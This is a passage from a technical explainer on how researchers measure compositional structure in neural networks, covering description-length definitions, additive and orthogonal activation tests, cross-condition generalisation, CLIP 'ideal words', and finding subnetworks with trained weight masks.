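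A network that gives every input the same vector also scores low, even though its TRE is perfect. The shortest program stores one 240-bit vector and needs no sentences, so the numerator and denominator of the ratio are equal and the score is 1. Elmoznino and colleagues put K(Z) in the numerator because they think a compositional code should be able to express many different things.

Smooth representations also score low, which is harder to defend. Suppose a network represents an object's size and brightness as two separate quantities that it reuses for every object. Discrete words can only approximate these quantities, so the reconstruction error is large. Elmoznino and colleagues say one could define a continuous version, but their definition covers only discrete parts. We therefore can't conclude from a low score alone that a network uses a lookup table.

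### Disagreements with topographic similarity

Elmoznino and colleagues checked the definition against intuition by generating artificial representations and comparing C(Z) with topographic similarity, the correlation between distances described earlier. By default, they used 1,000 samples, 16-word sentences, a vocabulary of 10 and vectors of 64 numbers with a little noise. They changed one setting at a time and repeated each test with ten random seeds. They could calculate the four terms directly because they had written the programs that generated the vectors.

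| Change | C(Z) | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Longer sentences, same vector size | Rises | Falls |
| Larger vectors, same sentences | Falls | Rises |
| Larger vocabulary | Rises sharply, then falls | Falls |
| One vector per group of words, with larger groups | Falls | Falls |

The worked example shows why C(Z) moves this way. If each sentence has six words instead of three and the vector still has 30 numbers, each word vector shrinks to five numbers and the semantics to 400 bits, while the sentences take twice as many bits to describe. The score rises from 13.5 to about 51. If the vector instead grows to 60 numbers and the sentences still have three words, the semantics doubles to 1,600 bits and the score falls to 7.2. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that both changes are right, because longer sentences involve more combining, while larger vectors only make each word more complicated.

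In the first three rows, though, every representation consists of shared word vectors. Only the last row moves towards a lookup table, because groups of words get their own vectors, and the two measures agree there. So the experiments support C(Z) as a measure of how much a code combines parts, but they don't include a lookup table that topographic similarity wrongly scores as compositional.

A second set of experiments used sentences with a grammar. Each grammatical rule had its own matrix for merging the vectors of two phrases into one, and the program applied these matrices from the bottom of the sentence's tree to the top. With vectors of 10 numbers, every extra rule adds a matrix of 200 numbers to the semantics. Other things being equal, a grammar that reuses a few rules therefore scores higher than one with many, whereas topographic similarity has no term for the number of rules.

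The raw score also depends on choices unrelated to reuse. Storing the numbers in the worked example at 16 bits instead of 8 would lower the score from 13.5 to 7.2, just as doubling the vector size did. The number of samples matters even more, because the lookup table is counted once but a sentence is counted for every sample. With 100,000 samples and no error, the lookup table scores 5.2 and the shared word vectors score about 1,250.

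Adding error makes this worse. Suppose each vector needs 10 bits of correction. With 1,000 samples, the lookup table scores 1.04 and the shared word vectors score 1.92. With a million samples, they score 1.97 and 2.00, because the table is a tiny part of the total. A lookup table can therefore score almost as well as shared word vectors if the sample is large enough. Researchers can guard against this by reporting the length of the semantics separately and comparing it with the length of a lookup table for the same data.

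### Estimating the lengths

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers must estimate it for real networks. Elmoznino and colleagues use prequential coding, which measures how quickly a network learns. They train a network on the first part of the data, count the bits needed to encode the next part using the network's predictions, add that part to the training data and repeat.

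Suppose five equal batches take 100, 60, 30, 20 and 20 bits to encode, for a total of 230. With the final network, encoding takes about 20 bits per batch, or 100 bits for all the data. The other 130 bits are the estimated length of the network itself. Simple functions get short estimates because a network can learn them from a few examples.

This method has a built-in control: the network has to predict each new batch before training on it, so every batch serves as a held-out test. If the vectors follow a lookup code, a new combination takes just as many bits to encode however many others the network has trained on. If they are built from shared word vectors, new combinations take fewer bits once the network has learned the words.

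The estimate also depends on the learner, because a poor choice of architecture or training method makes a simple function seem to need a long description. Overestimating the sentence terms raises the estimated ratio C(Z), while overestimating the semantics lowers it.

The version with external sentences is easier to estimate. Elmoznino and colleagues applied it to languages that artificial agents had invented for 64 objects, each with two attributes that could take eight values. One language came from ordinary training and the other from iterated learning, in which new agents repeatedly learn the language from earlier ones. Naming one object out of 64 takes six bits, so K(Z) is 64 × 6 = 384 bits for both languages. The comparison therefore depends on how quickly a new network learns to identify the object from the message. Elmoznino and colleagues collected 50 messages per object, or 3,200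 in total.

They also applied it to French, Spanish, German and Japanese. A translation model with 3.3 billion parameters translated 414,010 English image captions into each language, and a multilingual model with 278 million parameters turned each sentence into a vector, which stood in for its meaning. They assumed K(Z) was the same for all four languages instead of estimating it, so the scores are only relative. They kept the word vectors that the multilingual model had learned and retrained the rest, on samples that grew from 1,000 sentences to the full set. The estimate therefore includes the bits needed to describe how words are combined but leaves out those needed to describe the words themselves.

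Elmoznino and colleagues left out English because the sentence model had probably been trained on far more of it than of the other languages. They acknowledge that uneven training data could also affect the other four, through both the translations and the sentence vectors. A difference between German and Japanese could therefore come from the translation model or the sentence model rather than from the languages.

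Estimating C(Z) itself is harder because someone also has to find the sentences. Elmoznino and colleagues sketch a method but leave the implementation to future work. One network would turn each activation vector into a string of symbols, another would learn how probable each string is, and a third would rebuild the vector. The training objective covers only the sentences and the reconstruction error. To keep the other two terms short, they suggest relying on trained networks' tendency towards simple solutions or penalizing complexity. They warn that such networks are often unstable and can collapse to using very few symbols.

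Another way to estimate Kolmogorov complexity is to run huge numbers of very small programs and count how often each output appears, since simple outputs come up more often. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) discusses this method and cautions that measuring an object block by block can give a different result from measuring it whole, because the blocks may share information. This is a serious problem for measuring compositionality, since reuse consists of shared information.

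### Hiding the table in the language

Letting the program choose its own sentences creates a loophole. If the lookup code from the worked example were not limited to three words from a vocabulary of ten, each sentence could list its whole vector, with one symbol for each of the 30 numbers, and f would only have to copy it. The list of 1,000 vectors would move into the description of the language, which would have to specify which of these long sentences occur.

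The total is still about 250,000 bits, so this program is as short as the original to within a small constant. But the table's 240,000 bits now count only towards the numerator of the ratio. If the copying code takes 100 bits, the score rises from 1.04 to about 2,500, although the activations are the same.

This resembles Kazmi and Pelletier's objection to Zadrozny, that one could just map every expression to itself. The definition limits the vocabulary and length of the sentences, but this solves the problem only if the limits are too low for a sentence to spell out a vector. Researchers who estimate C(Z) therefore have to fix these limits in advance, instead of the form of the composition function. The version with external sentences avoids the problem as long as those sentences don't spell out the vectors.

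### A short description is not evidence of use

Even an exact value of C(Z) would only describe the activations. If the three words of the worked example enter an untrained network as separate blocks, the first layer adds up one vector per word, as it did for colour and shape. With 10 words and three positions, 30 vectors of 30 numbers are enough to describe the layer. These vectors take 7,200 bits and give a score of about 2.4, more than twice that of the lookup code. Researchers therefore need to score an untrained copy of the network for comparison.

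A trained network can also have activations with a short description that its later layers ignore. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) therefore treats length and accuracy as separate requirements. It measures the length of an explanation by adding up the bits needed to describe the network's components and the bits needed to interpret them. Separately, it requires the interpretation of every component to match what that component computes, to within a chosen tolerance. A short explanation that gets the components wrong fails this second test. (Other methods apply description length to the weights themselves.)

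### Comparing the parts with the whole

Elmoznino (2025) has since proposed a different definition in a blog post, where he calls the first one "a previous attempt of mine". Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026) developed the new definition further in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*. They point out that Kolmogorov complexity mixes structure with randomness. The worked example has the same problem, because the 9,970 bits for the sentences raise the score even though they only record which sentences happened to come up.

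The new definition splits the shortest description of any data x into a model, which captures the regularities, and a remainder, which captures the random details. It then cuts x into two parts, a and b, finds the best model of each part and of the whole, and asks how much of the whole's model is new:

C(a, b → x) = K(m_x | m_a, m_b).

The main example is a computer program split into two halves. If the same block of code appears once in each half, turning it into a function saves no space in either half alone, but it does save space in the whole program. The best model of the whole program therefore has a function that neither half's model had, and the score is positive. If the halves are unrelated, the best model just puts their two models side by side, and the score is close to zero. The score is also close to zero if the second half only reuses functions from the first.

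Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues tested an approximation by evolving 128-symbol strings to score highly on it and comparing them with strings evolved for total structure. Over ten runs, the first group had more deeply nested patterns, even though the rules describing them were fewer and shorter. In a similar test, images evolved for the approximation had repeated motifs, while those evolved for total structure often had unrelated bands of colour. These tests show that the approximation favours the intended kind of pattern in strings and images, but they don't measure reusable parts in a network.

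The approximation still depends on the compressor, and the experiments don't show how much the scores would change with a different one. The scores also depend on where one cuts the data. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues conjecture that the natural way to cut an object is the one that gives the highest total score over all its levels, but they haven't shown that this recovers the object's real parts.

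## Additive and orthogonal structure in activations

Addition is one of the simplest composition functions to describe and also one of the easiest to test. On a complete grid, researchers don't need gradient descent to find the best part vectors, because simple averages give them. Let c = (c₁, …, c_k) be a combination with one value for each of k attributes, such as colour and shape. The additive model of its activations is

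f(c) ≈ u₀ + u₁(c₁) + … + u_k(c_k).

Here u₀ is the average over the whole grid, and the vector for blue is the average over everything blue, minus u₀. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, proved that no other additive model has a smaller total squared error. If some combinations are missing, the averages become lopsided and researchers have to solve a least-squares problem instead. The score is the share of variance that the model explains:

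R² = 1 − Σ‖f(c) − prediction‖² / Σ‖f(c) − u₀‖².

R² is 1 when changing red to blue moves the activations by the same vector for every shape, so researchers can also test for additivity by comparing the directions of these shifts across shapes. On a small grid, this comparison reveals a lookup code more clearly than R² does.

### A perfect probe for a lookup code

A linear probe can read colour perfectly from the four-picture lookup code, but colour has a different direction for each shape:

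red circle − blue circle = (1, 0, −1, 0)
red square − blue square = (0, 1, 0, −1)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Here the cosine is 0. A colour probe trained only on circles learns the weights (1, 0, −1, 0), which give both squares a score of 0, so it performs at chance on squares. In the shared-part code, both differences are (1, −1, 0, 0), so their cosine is 1, and a probe trained on circles also works on squares.

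Researchers often also check whether the directions for different attributes are orthogonal (perpendicular). The lookup code passes this test because its average colour direction, (½, ½, −½, −½), and its average shape direction, (½, −½, ½, −½), have a cosine of 0. The same holds for a lookup code on a complete grid of any size. Orthogonality is therefore not evidence of shared parts unless the additive fit is also good.

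A good additive fit isn't enough for transfer either. Consider a "slanted" code with two units:

| Picture | Slanted code |
|---|---|
| red circle | (2, 1) |
| blue circle | (0, 1) |
| red square | (0, −1) |
| blue square | (−2, −1) |

Changing blue to red always adds (2, 0), so the code is perfectly additive. A probe trained on circles puts its boundary halfway between the blue circle and the red one, where the first unit equals 1. But changing the shape also moves the activations along the colour direction. This puts both squares on the blue side, so the probe labels the red square blue.

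| Test | Shared-part | Lookup | Slanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour probe trained on all four pictures | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Additive R² | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Cosine of colour directions, circles and squares | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cosine of average colour and shape directions | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Colour probe trained on circles, tested on squares | 100% | 50% | 50% |

### Parallelism and cross-condition generalisation

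*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) turned these comparisons into two scores. To compute either score, you first split the conditions of an experiment into two equal groups, such as red pictures and blue pictures.

Cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on some conditions from each group and tested on the others, averaged over every possible choice of training conditions. Ordinary cross-validation holds out trials but still trains on every condition, so a lookup code can pass it.

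The parallelism score needs no classifier. Pair each condition aᵢ in one group with a condition bᵢ in the other, and compute the direction between them:

vᵢ = (f(aᵢ) − f(bᵢ)) / ‖f(aᵢ) − f(bᵢ)‖.

The score is the average cosine vᵢ · vⱼ over all pairs of directions, using the pairing of conditions that makes this average highest. With eight conditions, there are four directions, six cosines and 24 possible pairings. Choosing the best pairing means researchers don't have to know which conditions correspond, but it also raises the score for random data. Bernardi and colleagues therefore compared the score with the same maximum on shuffled data.

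Their null model for CCGP is stricter. It moves the average activity for each condition to a random position while preserving the overall variance and the shape of the noise. The result is in effect a lookup code, since the conditions remain distinct but have nothing in common.

Researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in monkeys that had learned to respond to four images under two sets of rules. The rules switched without warning, so the monkeys had to keep track of the current context. Just after an image appeared, a linear classifier could decode the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex, in the 0.9 seconds before neurons began to respond to the image, decoding accuracy was similar and CCGP was about 0.8.

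CCGP for context was also lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, by 0.07 to 0.11 depending on the brain area. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 0.05 to 0.07, which wasn't significant, but its error margins were much wider. These results are therefore only weak evidence that CCGP tracks behaviour better than decoding does.

*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes a similar contrast. As the animals learned, ordinary decoding of shape didn't change, but decoding that had to transfer between sets of stimuli improved.

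Bernardi and colleagues also tested the scores on an artificial network where they knew which variables to expect. Its task was to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even, and as above 4 or not. Eight digits can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Linear classifiers could decode all of these splits from the last hidden layer with an average accuracy of 96%. Only the two splits from the task had a CCGP significantly above chance.

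More decodable splits can even be a sign of less sharing. The four-picture grid has three splits: colour, shape, and a mixed one that puts the red circle and blue square on one side. A linear probe can decode all three from the lookup code but only colour and shape from the shared-part code.

Many codes fall in between. Suppose one unit represents colour as +1 or −1, another represents shape the same way, and a third holds half their product. The third unit responds to combinations, and it reduces the cosine between the colour directions for circles and squares from 1 to 0.6. A colour probe trained on circles still classifies every square correctly. A perfect CCGP therefore shows that the code has a reusable colour direction, but doesn't rule out activity specific to each combination.

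CCGP can also fall below chance even when structure is present. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* trained a classifier to tell from neural activity whether a person's own position was on the left or right of a screen. Its CCGP was 0.73 for the position of the prey the person had chosen to chase and 0.32 for the prey they hadn't chosen. Both were far from the scores for shuffled labels. The low score means the direction was reversed for the unchosen prey. If a direction transfers perfectly in some tests and is reversed in others, the average can be 0.5, so researchers should also report the individual tests.

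### Ideal words in CLIP

Trager and colleagues applied the additive model to CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and the two are trained so that the vectors for an image and its caption have a high dot product. Trager and colleagues took captions such as "an image of a red bike", averaged their vectors as described above, and called the resulting part vectors "ideal words".

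They then used ideal words to classify photographs by adjective and noun. One dataset had 28,175 possible pairs, which they replaced with 360 ideal words. Accuracy on the pairs rose from 7.7% with the full captions to 11.5% with ideal words. On a dataset of shoes, accuracy fell from 12.4% to 10.8%.

The additive vectors worked about as well as the original ones, but this is a lenient test. Trager and colleagues proved that additive approximations give the same answer for an image as the original vectors whenever the best choice for each attribute doesn't depend on the others, even if the original vectors are far from additive. The accuracy figures therefore show that the non-additive part has little effect on classification accuracy, but that part could still be large.

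Some of the additivity could also come from the input, because captions about red things all contain the word "red". Trager and colleagues acknowledge this for many of their examples. As a counterexample, they plotted the vectors for "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", which formed a roughly parallel arrangement even though the inputs share no words. Six words are not much evidence, and a text encoder with random weights would have been a useful comparison.

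They also derived a condition under which CLIP's caption vectors are additive. In their analysis, the dot product of a caption vector and an image vector is the logarithm of the pair's probability, plus a constant. Because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, the caption vectors are additive exactly when the attributes are independent given the image, provided the image vectors span the whole space. Independence here means that for someone who can already see the image, learning its colour gives no further information about its shape.

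### When reliable transfer requires additivity and orthogonality

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) assumed that readouts trained on some combinations of attribute values work on all combinations, and worked out what this implies about the activations. A readout here is a linear function that scores every value of every attribute and predicts the highest-scoring value for each attribute.

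They set three requirements. Divisibility means that every combination has some region of activation space where the readout gives the right values. Transferability means that a readout trained on any permitted training set classifies every combination correctly, including those it wasn't trained on. Stability means that readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

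Their theorem covers attributes with two values each and readouts trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy loss. The permitted training sets can be either all sets of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations (just over half the grid) or sets with one central combination and the k others that differ from it in a single attribute. In both cases, the three requirements can hold only if the activations are exactly additive and the directions for different attributes are orthogonal.

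On the four-picture grid, both rules require training on three pictures, so we can follow the proof there:

1. Gradient descent on this loss approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. Scale the colour score so that the nearest red example gets +1 and the nearest blue one gets −1.
2. Suppose the training pictures are the red circle, blue circle and blue square. The red circle is the only red example, so it must score +1. Every picture is the only example of its colour in one of the four possible training sets. By stability, the readout is the same each time, so both red pictures score +1 and both blue ones score −1. The colour score therefore doesn't depend on shape. By the same argument, the shape score doesn't depend on colour.
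3. The maximum-margin boundary is perpendicular to the shortest line between the two classes. In the training set from step 2, this line runs from the red circle to some point between the blue circle and the blue square. If that point isn't the blue circle itself, moving along the line from blue to red makes the activations more circle-like.
4. Now replace the blue square with the red square. The shortest line runs from the blue circle to some point between the two red pictures, so moving from blue to red can't make the activations more circle-like. The readout hasn't changed, so this line has the same length and direction as the one in step 3. Both lines must therefore join the blue circle to the red circle.
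5. The same argument works for squares, with the same readout. Changing blue to red thus adds the same vector for both shapes, which makes the code additive. Moving along this vector doesn't change the shape score, so it is orthogonal to the shape direction.

In the slanted code, which lacks orthogonality, a colour readout trained on the red circle, blue circle and red square gets all four pictures right, but one trained on the red circle, blue circle and blue square labels the red square blue.

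Uselis and colleagues also proved the converse, that additive and orthogonal activations guarantee stable transfer under the same conditions. The theorem depends heavily on stability. When they dropped that requirement, they constructed activations that linear readouts classify perfectly but whose additive R² is as low as 0.32.

They call stability an idealisation, since real readouts will differ at least slightly between training sets. The theorem doesn't bound how far from additive the activations can be when stability holds only approximately. It also assumes that the encoder stays fixed while the readout is retrained, whereas in practice the encoder also learns from one particular dataset.

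### How many dimensions a grid needs

Uselis and colleagues proved that linear readouts for k attributes need activations with at least k dimensions. When each attribute has two values, its readout divides the activation space with one flat boundary, and the k boundaries together must separate all 2^k combinations. For example, two dimensions are too few for three attributes, because three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions and there are eight combinations.

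The number of values per attribute doesn't affect this bound, because all the values can lie along one line. Two dimensions are therefore enough for 25 colours and 25 shapes, whereas the lookup code uses 625 units. A stricter readout, which must give each value one fixed score when it is present and another when it is absent, needs at least 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions for k attributes with n values each, or 49 for this grid.

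Uselis and colleagues tested how close training gets to the lower bound by optimising vectors for whole grids from random starting positions. The vectors needed about k dimensions with ordinary cross-entropy and about 2k with a loss that treats each value as a separate yes-or-no question. Forcing all vectors to have the same length added roughly one dimension.

### Measurements on CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

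Uselis and colleagues then measured how closely pretrained image encoders match the theory. They tested several versions of CLIP, as well as SigLIP, which learns from captions with a different loss, and DINO, which learns from images alone. The main datasets were complete grids with one image per combination:

| Dataset | Attributes | Images |
|---|---|---|
| PUG-Animal | animal, background, size, texture | 39,168 |
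| dSprites | shape, size, orientation, colour, two position coordinates | 180,000 |
| MPI3D | object colour, shape and size, camera height, background colour, two position coordinates | 64,800 |

They first trained linear probes for the attributes and projected each embedding (the encoder's output vector) onto the directions the probes used. They then whitened the result, rescaling these directions to have equal variance. Without whitening, one dominant attribute can produce a high R² by itself. In a toy example where the embedding had no information about the second of two attributes, the R² was 0.99 before whitening and 0.56 afterwards.

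The pretrained encoders had an R² of 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The toy example shows that a score in this range could come from some attributes being fully additive and others absent, rather than from every attribute being partly additive.

A pure lookup code can't explain these scores. On grids this large, an additive model fitted to unrelated vectors would explain at most a few per cent of the variance, even in the directions where it fits best. The structure of the images is a more serious alternative explanation, because the random baseline's score is a substantial fraction of the trained score.

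The unexplained variance was spread over many directions, and Uselis and colleagues conclude that it has no particular structure. But a separate random vector for each combination would produce the same spread. With only one image per combination, researchers can't tell such a lookup component from variation between individual images. Several images of each combination would let them measure the two separately.

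To measure orthogonality, they computed the absolute cosine between the directions for different attribute values. It averaged 0.09 to 0.12 for values of different attributes and 0.53 to 0.55 for values of the same attribute. In an encoder with random weights, the average for different attributes was 0.32, so training seems to make the attributes more orthogonal.

This comparison doesn't rule out a lookup code. If every combination had its own random vector with 768 numbers, a typical size for these encoders, the average absolute cosine between attributes would be about 0.03, which is closer to perfect orthogonality than in any of the trained encoders. The similarity within attributes is more informative. In a lookup code, two of an attribute's n values have an absolute cosine of about 1/(n − 1). This averages about 0.27 over the attributes of these datasets, half of what Uselis and colleagues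 found.

They also counted the dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation among an attribute's part vectors. Attributes with a natural order, such as size or position, needed at most four and often one or two. In a version of CLIP, the six sizes in dSprites needed only one dimension. Attributes without an order, such as the type of animal, needed more. A lookup code would need nearly as many dimensions as there are values, so the low numbers are evidence that different sizes share a direction.

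### The correlation with accuracy on unseen combinations

To test whether additivity correlates with generalisation, Uselis and colleagues trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on a different 10%. Encoders with a higher R² had more accurate probes on all three datasets, and the encoder with random weights had both a low R² and low probe accuracy. The pattern held when they trained on between 0.1% and 99.9% of the combinations, though accuracy rose less with R² where it was already near its maximum.

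More additive encoders were also more accurate when CLIP-style text vectors replaced trained probes as the readouts, both on PUG-Animal and on a set of images described by an adjective and a noun.

The correlation fits the theory but doesn't show that additivity causes generalisation. An encoder that represents the attributes faintly will have a low R², because other variation in the images dominates, and its probes will be less accurate for the same reason. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare encoders whose probes are equally accurate on the combinations they were trained on. (Other studies have tested whether structural measures predict generalisation in different kinds of network.)

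The combinations were also new only to the probes. The encoders' original training data could have included similar images, so the results don't show how well the encoders would handle combinations that were new to them.

### How powerful the readout is

All of these results are about linear readouts. Uselis and colleagues point out that a sufficiently powerful readout could make any encoder look compositional by memorising the answers, as long as different inputs have different activations. An unrestricted composition function has the same problem.

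Even a linear probe can memorise labels when there are few combinations and many dimensions. With four units and four pictures, it can fit any labelling of the lookup code. It can also fit any labelling of Bernardi and colleagues' eight conditions using hundreds of neurons, which is why they needed to test on conditions the classifier hadn't been trained on. A linear probe has much less room to memorise dSprites, because the dataset has 180,000 combinations and the largest embeddings in the study have 1,280 dimensions. Control tasks measure this capacity directly by training a probe on random labels.

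If a network has a nonlinear readout, Uselis and colleagues treat every readout layer except the last as part of the encoder, then apply the theorem. The theorem then requires additive structure only in the input to that last, linear layer. Earlier layers could still use a lookup code that the readout's nonlinear layers convert into shared parts.

### Pictures with more than one object

The grid assumes that each picture has one value per attribute. Suppose instead that a picture contains a red circle and a blue square, and that the network adds up the vectors for their colours and shapes. The sum is red + circle + blue + square, which is the same as for a blue circle and a red square. The activations would be perfectly additive but wouldn't record which colour belongs to which shape.

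Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that a list of attributes leaves out this kind of binding, as well as spatial relations such as a cat on a person versus a person on a cat. An encoder could therefore meet all their requirements on a grid of single objects and still fail to distinguish these scenes. Tensor products avoid the problem by giving each part a role, but testing for them requires finding a vector for each pairing of part and role, not just one for each attribute value.

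## Finding a subnetwork for each subtask

To find out whether a network has separate parts for each subtask, researchers have to examine its weights as well as its activations. They can search for a subnetwork that performs the subtask with every other weight set to zero. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) showed how to find such subnetworks with gradient descent.

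### Training a mask

The search starts from a network that has already learned the whole task:

1. Freeze the network's weights.
2. Choose a subtask and collect examples that depend on it.
3. Multiply each weight by a mask value, which is 1 if the weight stays and 0 if it goes.
4. Adjust the mask values to reduce the error on the subtask plus a penalty for keeping weights.
5. Test the resulting subnetwork on the chosen subtask and on the others.
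6. Invert the mask, which removes the subnetwork and restores everything else, and run the same tests on this complement.

Gradient descent changes numbers gradually, but a mask value can only be 0 or 1. Csordás and colleagues therefore gave each weight an adjustable number called a logit, l, and kept the weight with probability σ(l) = 1/(1 + e^(−l)). A logit of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a logit of −1 gives 0.27. At each training step they drew two random numbers, U₁ and U₂, between 0 and 1, computed

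s = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ),

and kept the weight if s was above 0.5. The temperature τ doesn't affect how often this happens. Rounding s to 0 or 1 would normally block gradient descent, so they updated the logit as if they had used s itself. The penalty was proportional to the sum of the logits. At the end of training, they kept every weight whose probability was above 0.5. This is the Gumbel-sigmoid method, and *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) uses it to find subnetworks in speech models.

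Lepori and colleagues used continuous sparsification, which needs no random draws. Each weight has an adjustable number s, and its mask value during training is σ(βs). As β grows from 1 to its final value of 200, the mask value rises from 0.51 to 0.99995 if s is 0.05, and falls from 0.49 to 0.00005 if s is −0.05. The mask is therefore almost binary by the end of training, and rounding it changes very little.

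If the penalty is too weak, the masks keep weights they don't need and two separate subnetworks can seem to overlap, while too strong a penalty removes essential weights. Csordás and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by training a mask on the full task, raising the penalty until accuracy began to fall, and then lowering it slightly.

The lookup code for the four coloured shapes shows why researchers test the complement as well as the subnetwork. Suppose the network has one output for each word. A mask for colour keeps the weights leading to "red" and "blue" and removes those leading to "circle" and "square". The subnetwork then names colours but not shapes, as a real colour module would. But naming colours uses all four hidden units, so the mask also keeps the weights that feed them. The complement lacks those weights and so can't name shapes, whereas it still can in a network that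 uses the shared-part code.

A network could pass both tests without processing colour the same way for every shape. It could have two lookup tables, one storing a colour for each combination and the other storing a shape, and masks would separate them cleanly. To detect this, researchers can leave blue circles out of the mask's training data and then test the subnetwork on them. The penalty removes the table's entry for blue circles, because the training data never uses it, but keeps a shared blue unit, because blue squares use it.

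### Specialisation without reuse

Csordás and colleagues looked at whether a network uses different weights for different functions (specialisation) and the same weights wherever the same function occurs (reuse).

To test specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with an extra input specifying the operation. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs. To test reuse, they trained networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. They used feedforward networks, which process the input in one pass, and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network.

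In both experiments, each subnetwork scored 100% on its own function and at most 3% on the other. The complements gave a more varied picture:

| Network | Subnetwork removed | Accuracy on that function | Accuracy on the other function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | addition | 13% | 69% |
| Feedforward | multiplication | 17% | 20% |
| LSTM | addition | 2% | 6% |
| LSTM | multiplication | 2% | 1% |
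| Feedforward | first sum | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | second sum | 21% | 92% |
| LSTM | first sum | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | second sum | 2% | 99% |

Addition and multiplication were only partly separate. They shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. The two sums used almost entirely separate weights although they are the same function, so the networks had learned addition twice.

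The separate inputs and outputs could explain part of this, because the two sums can't share weights in the first and last layers. Csordás and colleagues therefore repeated the test but removed the subnetworks only from the hidden layers. For the inputs and outputs, they used a mask trained on both sums together. Removing the first sum's hidden weights left the feedforward network with 7% accuracy on the first sum and 62% on the second, and the LSTM with 16% and 97%. The separation therefore extends into the hidden layers, though less cleanly in the feedforward network.

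They also checked that their method could detect reuse. In a trained feedforward network, they copied the input and output weights of one sum to the other, so that the hidden layers had to process both sums identically. The two masks then matched almost perfectly in the hidden layers.

When Csordás and colleagues left the input and output layers unmasked, accuracy on both sums was still around 90% after they removed one sum's hidden subnetwork. They suggest that the hidden layers contain several subnetworks that can each compute the sum, in which case a mask may find one working copy of a function and miss the others. They couldn't explain why this appeared only in this setting.

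They think networks fail to reuse functions because reuse requires routing. To use one adder for both sums, a network must bring both pairs of numbers to the same place in the same format, then send each answer to a different output. Ordinary weights must route the data and transform it, and training rarely produces weights that do both.

### Weights for particular combinations

Csordás and colleagues then applied masks to SCAN, a benchmark in which models translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions. They first trained an LSTM and a transformer on every kind of command, so the weights could handle the full task. Then they trained masks on restricted sets of commands. In one set, "jump" appeared only on its own, while the other verbs appeared in combinations.

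Accuracy fell sharply on the combinations missing from the mask's training data. In the LSTM's output layer, the mask had removed almost half the weights for the action JUMP. If the networks had a general rule for "twice", a mask that kept "walk twice" working should also have kept "jump twice" working. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned separate weights for particular combinations. They found a similar drop in accuracy on school mathematics problems when they trained masks on easy examples and tested them on hard ones.

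This test has the same logic as leaving out the blue circle, but the penalty can make a shared part look like a lookup table. When "jump" occurs only on its own, the mask can keep just enough weights to make JUMP the top output in that one context and discard the rest, even if those belong to a single JUMP unit that the network uses in every command. Running the same procedure on a network built with a shared JUMP unit would show how much of the drop comes from the penalty. Lepori and colleagues also point out that the study never looked for a subnetwork for a general operation such as repetition.

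### Splitting one rule into two subtasks

Lepori and colleagues asked whether a network trained on one rule learns the two subtasks that make it up. Their networks received four pictures and had to pick the odd one out. In the inside-contact task, each picture contains two shapes, and in three of the pictures one shape is inside the other and touches it. The network turns each picture into a vector, compares the vectors using dot products and picks the picture whose vector is least similar to the rest. Guessing gives 25% accuracy.

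A network could solve this by detecting "inside" and "contact" separately, or by comparing each picture with a template for the whole rule. To find an "inside" subnetwork, Lepori and colleagues trained a mask on a version of the task in which only "inside" mattered. They then gave the subnetwork and its complement two tests, each with three pictures that followed the full rule:

- **Target test.** In the odd picture, the shapes touch but neither is inside the other, so the network needs "inside" to find it.
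- **Other test.** In the odd picture, one shape is inside the other but they don't touch, so the network needs "contact".

Their score is the accuracy on the target test minus the accuracy on the other test. They expected the following differences:

| What the network learned | Subnetwork | Complement |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate subtasks | positive | negative |
| One combined template | zero | zero |

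In this design, both subtasks lead to the same answer through the same outputs. A mask therefore can't separate them by deleting outputs, the way it could separate colour from shape in the lookup code.

The study covered three visual rules and two grammatical ones. Each visual rule combined two of "inside", "contact" and the number of shapes. In the subject-verb task, three sentences had a singular subject and a singular verb, while the fourth had either a plural subject or a plural verb. The other language task matched pronouns such as "herself" with the nouns they referred to. Lepori and colleagues trained three networks per task, using ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50 (convolutional image networks) and BERT-Small (a four-layer language model).

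Lepori and colleagues also tried vision transformers in 16 configurations, but none reached the required 90% accuracy on any task. The best scored 86% on number-contact, 54% on inside-number and 46% on inside-contact. They excluded these networks because studying how a network divides up a task requires a network that can solve it. The vision results therefore apply only to convolutional networks.

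The subnetworks were significantly selective in all 16 combinations of architecture, task and subtask, but the complements' scores differed significantly from zero in only eight. ResNet50 had the predicted pattern for both subtasks of inside-number, for "contact" but not "number" in number-contact, and for neither subtask of inside-contact. In BERT-Small, the complement scores were significant for three of the four subtasks, but not for the number of the verb.

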